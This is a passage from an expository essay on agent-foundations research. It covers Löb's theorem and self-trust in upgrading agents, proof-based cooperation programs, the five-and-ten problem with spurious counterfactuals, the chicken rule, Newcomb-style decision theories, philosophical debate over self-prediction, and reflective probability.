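Weaver's own proposal adds a symbol W to the language, where W(A) means "A is assertible", or that there is a perfect rational justification, or warrant, for A. One axiom, called capture, is A → W(A). The converse, W(A) → A, is not an axiom. W also applies to sentences that contain W, so there is a sentence D equivalent to ¬W(D). Assuming D gives ¬W(D), but capture gives W(D), which is a contradiction, so D is false. If the converse were also an axiom, W(D) → D and ¬D would give ¬W(D), which is equivalent to D, and the system would be inconsistent. For sentences that contain W, Weaver also has to give up the law that every sentence is either true or false.

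Let S⁺ be S with this symbol, Weaver's axioms for it, and a further axiom that the other axioms are assertible. S⁺ proves that all its theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to another one. S⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because S⁺ cannot infer A from W(A). Weaver proves that if the axioms of S are true, S⁺ never proves a false sentence of arithmetic and never proves that such a sentence is assertible. The consistency of S is not enough to guarantee this. PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

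The agent then follows an extra rule that if A permits an action, so does W(A). This settles all four of Weaver's cases. For example, given "A or □A", S⁺ derives W(A) from either disjunct. The agent still cannot prove A. It acts anyway because its designers gave it the extra rule, so the trust that S cannot supply comes from them.

A successor that takes its own actions is harder to approve. Weaver gives each agent a constant, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on without end. The first agent acts if it can prove that the action leads to G with κ₁ copies of W in front, and the second needs κ₂ copies. If the second agent does b, S⁺ has proved that b leads to G with κ₂ copies. That theorem is assertible, and by capture so is the fact that the second agent does b. Combining them adds one more W in front of G, for a total of κ₁ copies, so the first agent can approve the second.

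No ordinary whole numbers can serve as these constants, because a descending sequence of whole numbers has to end. The system is consistent only because any one proof mentions finitely many of the constants. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, has a standard one. He also suggests a simpler solution, restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Similarly, a commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with tiling research, was more interested in AI systems whose learning algorithm has a fixed top level, if such systems could still become very powerful.

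### Logics of knowledge and belief

Löb's theorem does not depend on □ meaning provability. It applies to anything that satisfies the three conditions, if the language also contains the sentence L. Philosophers and game theorists use logics in which K(A) means that an agent knows A and B(A) means that it believes A. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that three of the most common ones satisfy all the conditions:

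| Logic | Main axioms beyond conditions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| S4 (knowledge) | What the agent knows is true; if it knows A, it knows that it knows A |
| S5 (knowledge) | What the agent knows is true; if it does not know A, it knows that it does not |
| KD45 (belief) | The agent does not believe contradictions; it knows by introspection what it believes and what it does not |

Condition 3 is the S4 axiom about knowing that one knows, and it follows from the other axioms in S5. Both logics contain K(A) → A for every A, so once sentences like L are available, Löb's theorem makes every A provable, including contradictions. KD45 has no axiom that beliefs are true, but it does have an axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction. This is equivalent to "if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction holds". By condition 1 the agent believes this statement, and Löb's theorem then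 implies that it believes the contradiction.

Users of these logics can reply that the language has no sentences like L. Ahrenbach answers that people understand such sentences, and that game theorists already rely on self-reference when they define common knowledge as "A, and everyone knows this sentence". The second point is weak because L appears in its own if-part, while the common knowledge sentence never refers to itself in the if-part of a conditional or under a negation. Definitions that avoid both are harmless for the same reason that Higuchi's sets of rules all had fixed points.

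Ahrenbach's repair drops both introspection axioms, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. In their place, one of his two new logics requires that an agent that believes A does not rule out that it knows A. The repair blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem, but the new logics still lead to a contradiction if they contain a sentence D equivalent to "the agent does not know D". They keep K(A) → A and condition 1, by which the agent knows whatever the logic proves. If the agent knew D, D would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know D, which makes D true. But this is a proof of D, so by condition 1 the agent knows D. Richard Montague published essentially this argument in 1963. A consistent logic that contains such sentences has to give up more than introspection. Weaver, for instance, gives up the counterpart of K(A) → A.

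### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

An agent that weighs probabilities does not need a proof before it acts. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that any such agent tiles. How an agent can assign consistent probabilities to statements about its own probabilities is a separate problem. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give some first theorems, which they call mathematical sketches. They define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

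Their agents use Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In a version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, assigning an action to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it reaches its decisions. So for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is just as good, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and no part of the agent has to trust another.

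UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it has to rely on choices it has not yet worked out, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and presses again. It knows which round it is in, and it gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. One can assume these cases never arise and then prove that UDT 1.0 tiles, but Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it makes the agent trust itself for no reason connected with how it decides.

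Their main theorem assumes less about coordination. The agent knows that its later action will be whatever its decision rule selects, but it does not have to know which action that is. The theorem then shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. This is the kind of trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, but it has a price:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and the new response cannot be another self-modification.
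- Modifying the code is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it while already having the new response.
- Even without knowing which action it will choose later, the agent must not underestimate how good that action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move.

The third assumption comes close to requiring the agent to predict itself after all. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes it by letting the agent's estimate fall short by ε. The error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so no self-modification looks better than every alternative by more than ε. For full tiling, ε must shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the bound must hold for all available self-modifications at once.

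The theorems also don't cover the planner's main reason for upgrading. They describe agents that can already calculate the best action, but the planner wants new code because its present code is too slow or too crude to do that. An agent that "never strictly prefers" to modify itself may still do so if it is indifferent. Demski and colleagues say a realistic theorem will have to deal with agents of limited computing power, but they offer only conjectures about how.

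### Programs that cooperate because of Löb's theorem

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In one version of the game, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. One simple program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two copies cooperate, but it defects if the opponent's code contains even one extra space.

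Bárász and colleagues (2014) and later Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied programs that look for proofs instead. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs in S of at most k symbols. It cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If everything S proves is true, no opponent can defect while DupocBot cooperates.

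DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if k is large enough, although each program seems to be waiting for the other. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If P has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. S can prove this implication from the program's code. Löb's theorem then suggests that S proves P, but the proof also has to fit within k symbols. Andrew Critch's bounded version of the theorem (2019) shows that a short enough proof exists for every sufficiently large k.

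The upgrade planner was stuck because it could not prove □P → P. DupocBot's code makes that implication true for one particular P, much as Henkin's sentence does, so S can prove the implication for that P.

James Payor found a shorter proof of the same kind of cooperation. Let E be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose that each member cooperates exactly when S proves □E → E. Then S proves □(□E → E) → E. E implies □E → E, so by conditions 1 and 2, □E implies □(□E → E), which implies E. S therefore proves □E → E. By condition 1, it also proves □(□E → E), and E follows. The proof needs neither condition 3 nor a sentence like L.

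DupocBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get more by defecting. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent decides by searching for proofs in PA, PrudentBot has to prove that such a search will fail. PA cannot prove that a search for a proof in PA will fail without proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot looks for this second proof in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

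### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. They also listed the properties a proof system should have without choosing a particular system. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify one completely. It is PA with two extra symbols, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without settling which. The length of a proof is its number of symbols.

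Because the axioms treat the two actions alike, exchanging their symbols throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The exchange also turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's. Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate with it. The exchanged proof shows that DupocBot will defect against CupodBot, and because it has the same length, CupodBot finds it and defects. DupocBot's proof then has a false conclusion, which is impossible because everything the system proves is true. So DupocBot finds nothing and defects, and by the same symmetry CupodBot finds nothing and cooperates. This holds for every k. Each program searches for a proof of a true statement and fails to find one. The argument depends on the symmetry between the actions, so it would not carry over directly to a proof system that simply defined "cooperate" as 0.

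Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a proof assistant whose small core program verifies each step. An earlier Lean library by A. M. Berns covers the agents of Bárász and colleagues, but without limits on proof length. AI agents wrote most of the new formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines. Lean checks every proof, so a reader does not have to trust the AI agents, but does have to trust that ten basic definitions, and the logic library beneath them, capture what Duclaux and colleagues meant.

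Some pairings remain undecided. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot the search fails, because DupocBot is a different program, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot does, and that proof must show, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search through proofs of up to k symbols fails.

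Duclaux and colleagues show by a diagonal argument that such a short proof cannot always exist. A program might search for a proof that it defects against its copy, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. The search therefore fails, so the program defects. If every failed search had a short enough proof of its failure, the program could have used that proof to prove that it defects, and its search would have succeeded.

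Whether DupocBot's proof about CupodTrollBot fits within the limit depends on an open question about a finite version of Gödel's second theorem. For any n, the system can prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, because that is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of this proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed positive power of n, but nobody knows whether the proof can be written in about n symbols. If DupocBot's proof fits within the limit, then about n symbols are enough, and both programs cooperate. If it doesn't fit, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates. The Lean theorem for this pairing states both outcomes with their conditions.

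## How can an agent weigh actions it knows it will not take?

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate because their code makes one implication about their own behaviour provable, and from that implication Löb's theorem gives a proof that they cooperate. The same theorem can lead an agent to choose $5 over $10. The mistake comes from how the agent evaluates the action it doesn't take.

To pick the action with the highest score, an agent needs a function from actions to outcomes that covers even the actions it will reject. Alexei's game is such a function, but Emmy's world includes the program that makes her choice. If that world is deterministic and she knows her own code, she may be able to deduce what she will do. She then knows the outcome of one action, but many different functions fit that single pair.

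### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two programs, A and U, which can refer to each other's code by the same method that a quine uses:

```
U:  if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A:  for all x and y in {0, 5, 10}, search for a proof of
      "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
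    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

An agent that used probabilities would instead score the $10 bill by asking how likely each payoff is, given that it takes that bill:

P(U = 10 | A = 10) = P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, both numbers on the right are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. An ideal Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own code, it is certain of its own action.

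Program A avoids the division but has a different problem. In standard logic, "if A() = 10, then U() = y" is false only when A() = 10 and U() ≠ y, so if A returns 5, the statement is true for every y. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0", and suppose the search is long enough to find a proof of P if there is one.

1. If S proves P, the search finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0.
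2. A then returns 5, and so does U.
3. That makes both halves of P true, the second because A does not return 10.
4. S can derive all this from the code, so S proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
6. The search finds the proof, and A returns 5.

P and every other line of the argument are true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because the agent rejects the $10 based on a statement that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. The same thing can happen without proofs, and they call the general problem "spurious counterfactuals". The agent will not learn from experience that it made a mistake, since it never takes the $10 and never sees what it would have received.

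The result depends on the order of the last two lines of A. If A looked for proofs that favoured the $10 and took the $5 by default, the same reasoning would lead it to take the $10, which is the right choice, but for an equally bad reason.

An online post, *question issue with the 5 10 problem*, disputes the first step because the argument moves from "S proves P" to "the agent finds a proof of P in its particular search", which is a different claim. The gap is real, since a proof might exist but be too long for the search to find. The bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Critch first set out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), deals with limited searches. The objection is stronger when the search procedure is more complicated and the agent also has to know the order in which it looks for proofs.

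### Changing the order of the search

Suppose A looks at short proofs first and acts on the first one that gives a payoff for both bills. It takes the $10, because the honest proof follows almost directly from the code of U. In a more complicated universe, the honest proof may be very long, but a spurious proof hardly grows, because it relies on the agent's own rule instead of on how the universe works.

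Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly which search orders are safe for one kind of agent. The agent has an oracle, an idealised device that determines whether PA proves any given sentence, so it never misses a provable one. For each action, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves would follow. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

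Suppose the agent starts with 5 for the $5 bill and with 0 for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent takes the $5, PA would also prove that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent would then record 5 and 0, and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent takes the $5, so the agent takes it. If the agent had started with 10 for the $10 bill, it would have recorded 10 immediately and taken the $10.

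Benson-Tilsen proved that the only strategy that guarantees the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, is to start with the highest payoff the agent considers possible for every action. If PA then proves that the agent will not take some action, PA also proves that the action would yield the maximum, so the agent takes an action whose recorded payoff is the maximum. The agent receives that payoff because PA proves only truths. If PA does not prove of any action that the agent will not take it, every recorded payoff is the true one.

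### Acting against any proof of one's own action

Vladimir Nesov had already proposed a more direct rule with the same effect. The agent first checks whether S proves that the agent will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action. Researchers call this the chicken rule, because the agent is "playing chicken with the universe".

If S proves only truths, the agent never has to carry out the threat. S cannot prove that the agent will reject the $10, since the agent would then take it and S would have proved a falsehood. S also cannot give the spurious proof that taking the $10 yields 0. U's code implies that taking it yields 10, so S could combine the two results to prove that the agent rejects the $10, which it cannot do.

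In Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), an agent with this rule always takes whichever action S proves to be best, if there is one. Slepnev, a programmer who developed the model with Nesov, preferred it to an earlier version that searched for proofs up to a fixed length, because the description of the universe doesn't determine the length. He also rejected a suggestion to ignore a conditional if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first half. Someone could change the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the wrong conditionals would then pass the test.

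The chicken rule has several drawbacks. No ordinary program can replace the oracle, and the rule works by preventing the agent from knowing what it will do, which Benson-Tilsen describes as sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also doubts that an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. For agents that use probabilities, the natural equivalent is to immediately take any action with probability zero. In the framework he considers, this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal.

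Under this rule, S can also prove that if the agent takes the $5, it does so because S has proved that it won't. So in every situation consistent with S where the agent takes the $5, S has proved something false. This does no harm when U depends only on which bill the agent takes, but it could if U also depended on whether S is sound. A later formulation in provability logic, the logic of the symbol □, needs neither the rule nor an oracle, but it requires the whole world to be a formula of that logic, and real environments don't have that form.

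### Exploring at random

Real agents are never completely certain what they will do, because hardware can fail. This uncertainty avoids the division by zero, but the resulting probabilities can still be useless. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent therefore calculates that if it turns right, it is damaged and likely to suffer other harm. If it always turns left for this reason, it does so without having learned anything about the road on the right.

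An agent can instead take each action with some small probability ε and learn from the results. It must be unable to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and disregard the results. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that becomes too sure of its action should take a different one, which makes exploration similar to the chicken rule.

The agent learns the effect of taking an action unpredictably, which may differ from the effect of taking it as a matter of policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job guarding valuable objects, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent might profit from a single random theft that the interviewer didn't predict, but it would not get the job if its policy were to steal whenever it could.

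Exploration does not help in the Troll Bridge problem. In the version in *pitfalls with proofs*, a robot called Rob can swim across a river for a utility of 0 or use a bridge for a utility of 1. A troll under the bridge can read Rob's code and will blow up the bridge if Rob crosses without expecting to gain, which would cause Rob a large loss of utility. Suppose Rob proves that crossing leads to an explosion. He then expects to lose by crossing, so if he crosses anyway, the troll blows up the bridge. Rob can therefore prove that if "crossing leads to an explosion" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, he can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so he swims. Whenever Rob crosses as an experiment, the troll blows up the bridge, and each explosion seems to confirm the proof.

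The proposed remedy is to let the proof lower what Rob expects conditional on crossing without changing his estimate of what *would* happen if he crossed. This blocks the argument but does not explain where that estimate comes from. Rob could also treat his proofs as only 99.9% reliable, but Demski considers this unprincipled because Rob would then make worse decisions if he were more logical.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy's dilemma

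An agent's decision procedure can also appear elsewhere in the world. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a reliable predictor has placed $1,000 in one box. It has placed $1,000,000 in a second, opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the second box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
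| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The copy's dilemma is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other player runs the same code and has had the same experiences. These payoffs have the required pattern:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $4 | $1 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the action the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box, as it would at any accuracy above 50.05%. It also cooperates with its copy, because its own cooperation is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates.

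Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best result. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so nothing the agent does now can change their contents, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the second box contains. A causal agent therefore takes both. It also defects against its copy, because defecting yields $1 more whatever the copy does. The theory's defenders can point out that taking both is the better choice given what is in the boxes, but critics can reply that agents who take one box generally leave with far more money.

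Learning from random exploration tends to push an agent towards the causal answer. Suppose an agent usually takes one box but occasionally takes both at random, and the predictor can foresee only its usual behaviour. When the agent takes both, it receives $1,001,000, so it learns that taking both pays more. Once it regularly takes both, the predictor leaves the second box empty. If the agent then experiments by taking only that box, it gets nothing, so it has no reason to change back.

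Under updateless decision theory, which the tiling theorems use, an agent acts on the commitment that would have been best to make in advance. Before the predictor fills the boxes, the best commitment is to take one box. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The predictor and the copy compute the same function as the agent, or a close approximation, so the agent chooses the output that would have the best results wherever it occurs. Both theories recommend taking one box and cooperating with the copy.

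Functional and evidential decision theory differ when an action is a sign of something that does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In the textbook treatment, an evidential agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. Functional and causal agents smoke if they enjoy it, because whether they have the gene does not depend on what they decide.

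Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show how updateless theory differs from evidential and causal theory. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own losses are set so that he does best by stating his true belief. If Alice sees a low card, she loses nothing by showing it, so evidential and causal agents both show it. But Bob can predict how Alice reasons. If she shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is always 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. An updateless agent therefore keeps a low card hidden, even though showing it would save 25 cents in that case.

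Updateless theory requires the agent's earlier self to have foreseen every situation the agent might face. An agent smaller than its world will think of possibilities that its earlier self did not consider, and the theory does not specify what it should do about those.

### Counterfactuals about logical facts

| Theory | How it evaluates an action it will not take | Newcomb's problem | Copy's dilemma |
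|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions its beliefs on the action | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal | Supposes that the physical act is different and that earlier events are the same | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless | Supposes that its algorithm follows a different policy | One box | Cooperate |
| Functional | Supposes that its decision function has a different output | One box | Cooperate |

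A causal agent can imagine that something intervenes between its code and its hand, so that the hand takes the other bill. This breaks a physical regularity but no law of logic, and Pearl's account of causation shows how to calculate the results. In functional theory, the agent supposes that the code itself returns something different. For a fixed program with fixed input, that is as impossible as 7 × 8 being 54. The agent has to work out which other facts would also change, and it can't use logic to do so because anything follows from an impossibility. The same problem arises in updateless theory if the agent knows which policy its algorithm follows. Wei Dai's original version conditions on statements about the algorithm, so such an agent can end up with 0/0 again.

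In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can compare its actions by replacing A() in the universe program with a blank, filling the blank with 5 and then with 10, and comparing the results. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this method gives the right values. However, someone has to mark where the blanks are. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's code runs once in its own body and once inside the predictor, where it may have been rewritten to look different. If the agent fills only the blank for its own body, it gets the causal answer.

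Slepnev's agent does not need anyone to mark its copies. It finds them by deduction, and the following two statements follow from the code of the problem alone:

- If A takes one box, U returns 1,000,000.
- If A takes both boxes, U returns 1,000.

With the chicken rule in place, S can prove no other payoffs, so the agent takes one box. But this kind of deduction also makes spurious proofs possible, so it needs the chicken rule or something like it to be safe. Filling in blanks avoids spurious proofs but misses disguised copies, including those that deduction can prove equivalent.

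Approximate copies are harder still. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies and less over approximate ones, and ask how this would work. In the discussion of his post, Slepnev said he did not know how to approach games in which the players' payoffs differ. Demski and Garrabrant listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem in 2019, and none of the methods described here is an accepted solution. They also consider that there may be no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent. Even then, they think, we would need to explain why people reliably take the $10. A person who is sure of taking the $10 may think "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5, but this absurd prediction is harmless because it counts against the worse option.

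### Should a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Philosophers were debating whether an agent should have beliefs about its present choice before anyone wrote these programs. Wolfgang Spohn in 1977 and Isaac Levi from 1989 argued that someone choosing among several options should not assign a probability to taking any of them. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) calls this the strong thesis. The weak thesis forbids only probabilities of 0 and 1. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) weakens it further, requiring only that every option remain a serious possibility. An option with probability zero can still be a serious possibility, just as a fair coin could land heads forever.

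Spohn's argument starts from the idea that the bets a person would accept reveal their probabilities. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem can buy a bet that it will take the $5. If the bet costs $12 and pays $18, it adds $6 to the $5. The total of $11 is more than $10, so the agent should buy the bet and take the $5. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, the total is only $7, so the agent should refuse it. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, which is supposed to reveal the agent's probability. But the agent responds only to the size of the gain, so the bets reveal no probability.

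In Levi's version, a bet pays $1 if the agent takes the $10 rather than the $5. The agent can buy the bet and take the $10 in a single decision, so the bet is worth any price up to $1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent must then assign probability 1 to taking the $10. By the weak thesis, the $5 is no longer an option, so a rule to choose the better bill excludes nothing. Levi wants principles of choice to exclude something, so he denies that the agent should assign probabilities to its own options.

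Rabinowicz replies that an agent may be willing to buy the bet and take the $10 without being willing to buy the bet alone. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but should not accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi answers that the bet and the action are part of the same choice, so there can be no doubt about whether the agent will do both. Rabinowicz accepts that ordinary bets cannot measure such probabilities, because offering a bet changes what the agent will do. He concludes that probabilities are less closely tied to bets than Spohn and Levi assume. He also describes an unusual bet that could, in principle, measure these probabilities. The agent agrees to a price without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell the bet, so the agreement gives it no reason to prefer either action.

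Levi concedes that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own options without contradiction, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" if they play no part in calculating expected values. Rabinowicz suggests that they have two uses. They let an agent spend less time on an unattractive option it is unlikely to choose, and they explain why some decisions are unstable. In the Death in Damascus case, for example, a person must choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he predicted the person would go. The more the person leans towards Damascus, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better the other city looks. Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the arguments against assigning these probabilities and proposes further uses for them.

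The causal decision theorist James Joyce also rejects Levi's thesis. He argues that an agent's beliefs about its own acts are essential to its freedom but do not help to justify those acts. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that most of this disagreement is about words. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief, while Levi's side does not. Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do, which Liu and Price regard as Levi's thesis in different terms. But Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* describes the thesis as the stronger claim that taking such evidence into account is irrational.

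Under the strong thesis, an agent's self-model should be designed to contain no forecast of the choice the agent is now making. This would remove the division by zero, provided the agent can hold a belief about what follows from an action without holding one about how likely it is to take that action. Rabinowicz thinks it can, and imagines a mind in which one part makes the forecast and screens it off from the part that chooses. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is 80% sure that the second box is full, and would be 99% sure if it took one box and 1% sure if it took both. These numbers imply that it will take one box with probability (0.80 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or about 81%. To have no probability for its choice, it must therefore also have none for whether the box is full. An agent that knows its own code could deduce a deleted forecast again, so it would also have to stop certain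 deductions, or make them impossible as the chicken rule does.

If Joyce and Rabinowicz are right, an agent's self-model can include a forecast of its own choice, which the agent revises as it deliberates. The agent then needs a way to evaluate taking the $10 that does not depend on how likely it is to do so. Causal decision theory provides one for physical acts, but an agent that follows it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

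The upgrade planner can predict its later decisions on either view, since Levi allows predictions about choices the agent is not yet making. But the strong thesis also covers any event whose probability depends on the present choice. While the planner is deciding whether to install a new version, it could estimate how likely its next upgrade is to succeed with the new version and without it. If those estimates differ, then under the strong thesis it should not assign an overall probability to the next upgrade succeeding.

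## How can a reasoner hold beliefs about its own reasoning?

When deciding whether to install a new version, the upgrade planner may be unsure how that version will handle some task. It has both the new code and the task in memory, but it hasn't had time to run the code. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. People face it constantly, but the standard rules of probability don't allow for it.

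### Why probability theory leaves no room for logical uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways a reasoner can be unsure about the output of a computer whose algorithm it knows. The input may depend on a coin toss the reasoner didn't see, or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, a calculation the reasoner hasn't done. Thinking for longer can settle the question about π, but the reasoner has to look at the coin to learn how it landed.

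The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7. The same is true of the output of any program that stops, because a finite calculation proves what the output is.

The usual argument for these laws is that someone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can do this to anyone who hasn't, so by that standard a rational person must already know all of mathematics. Some philosophers suggested enforcing P(A) ≤ P(B) only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B, but this doesn't settle what to believe before the proof.

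No program can follow the laws in full. Suppose a program could compute, to any requested precision, probabilities that obey them and give every theorem of PA probability 1. Program D, which does the opposite of what its predictor forecasts, could then use these probabilities as the forecast. It would compute the probability of "D outputs 1" to within 1/4, then output 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. PA proves what D outputs, so this probability must be 1 if D outputs 1 and 0 if D outputs 0. But D outputs 0 when the probability is 1, and 1 when it is 0, so no program can compute such probabilities.

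### A probability function that describes itself almost exactly

Even with unlimited computation, could an ideal reasoner have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities? Tarski's theorem rules out the equivalent for truth. Logicians usually respond by defining truth for one language inside a richer one, or by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that the second approach leaves many ordinary sentences undefined as well as the paradoxical ones, and that the language has no predicate for identifying the undefined sentences. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability.

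They call a function P coherent if P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true, for some way of dividing weight among all models. (A model is, roughly, a complete way things could be.) They then add a symbol for P to the language, so that P('φ') is a term for the probability of the sentence φ. As the online *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains, one would like P to satisfy this condition for all sentences φ and fractions a and b:

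a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

No coherent probability function P can assign probability 1 to statements about its own probabilities exactly when those statements are true. To see why, let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 1. If P(G) is below 1, the reasoner must be certain that it is, and therefore certain of G, which contradicts P(G) being below 1. If P(G) = 1, the reasoner is certain that P('G') < 1, so that statement must be true, which contradicts P(G) = 1.

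Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only half of it:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

Now let G be equivalent to P('G') < 0.6.

- If P(G) were 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that P('G') is below 0.6. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.7, the reasoner would be certain that P('G') is above 0.6, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.6, the reasoner is certain that P('G') lies between 0.59 and 0.61, between 0.599 and 0.601, and so on. Every one of these intervals extends to both sides of 0.6, so none of them settles whether G is true.

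If the condition also covered "P('G') is at least 0.6", the reasoner in the third case would be certain that G is false, which would again be a contradiction. With only strict inequalities, it stays unsure whether G is true. Because P(G) = 0.6, it gives probability 0.6 to P('G') being below 0.6, where the difference is smaller than any positive fraction.

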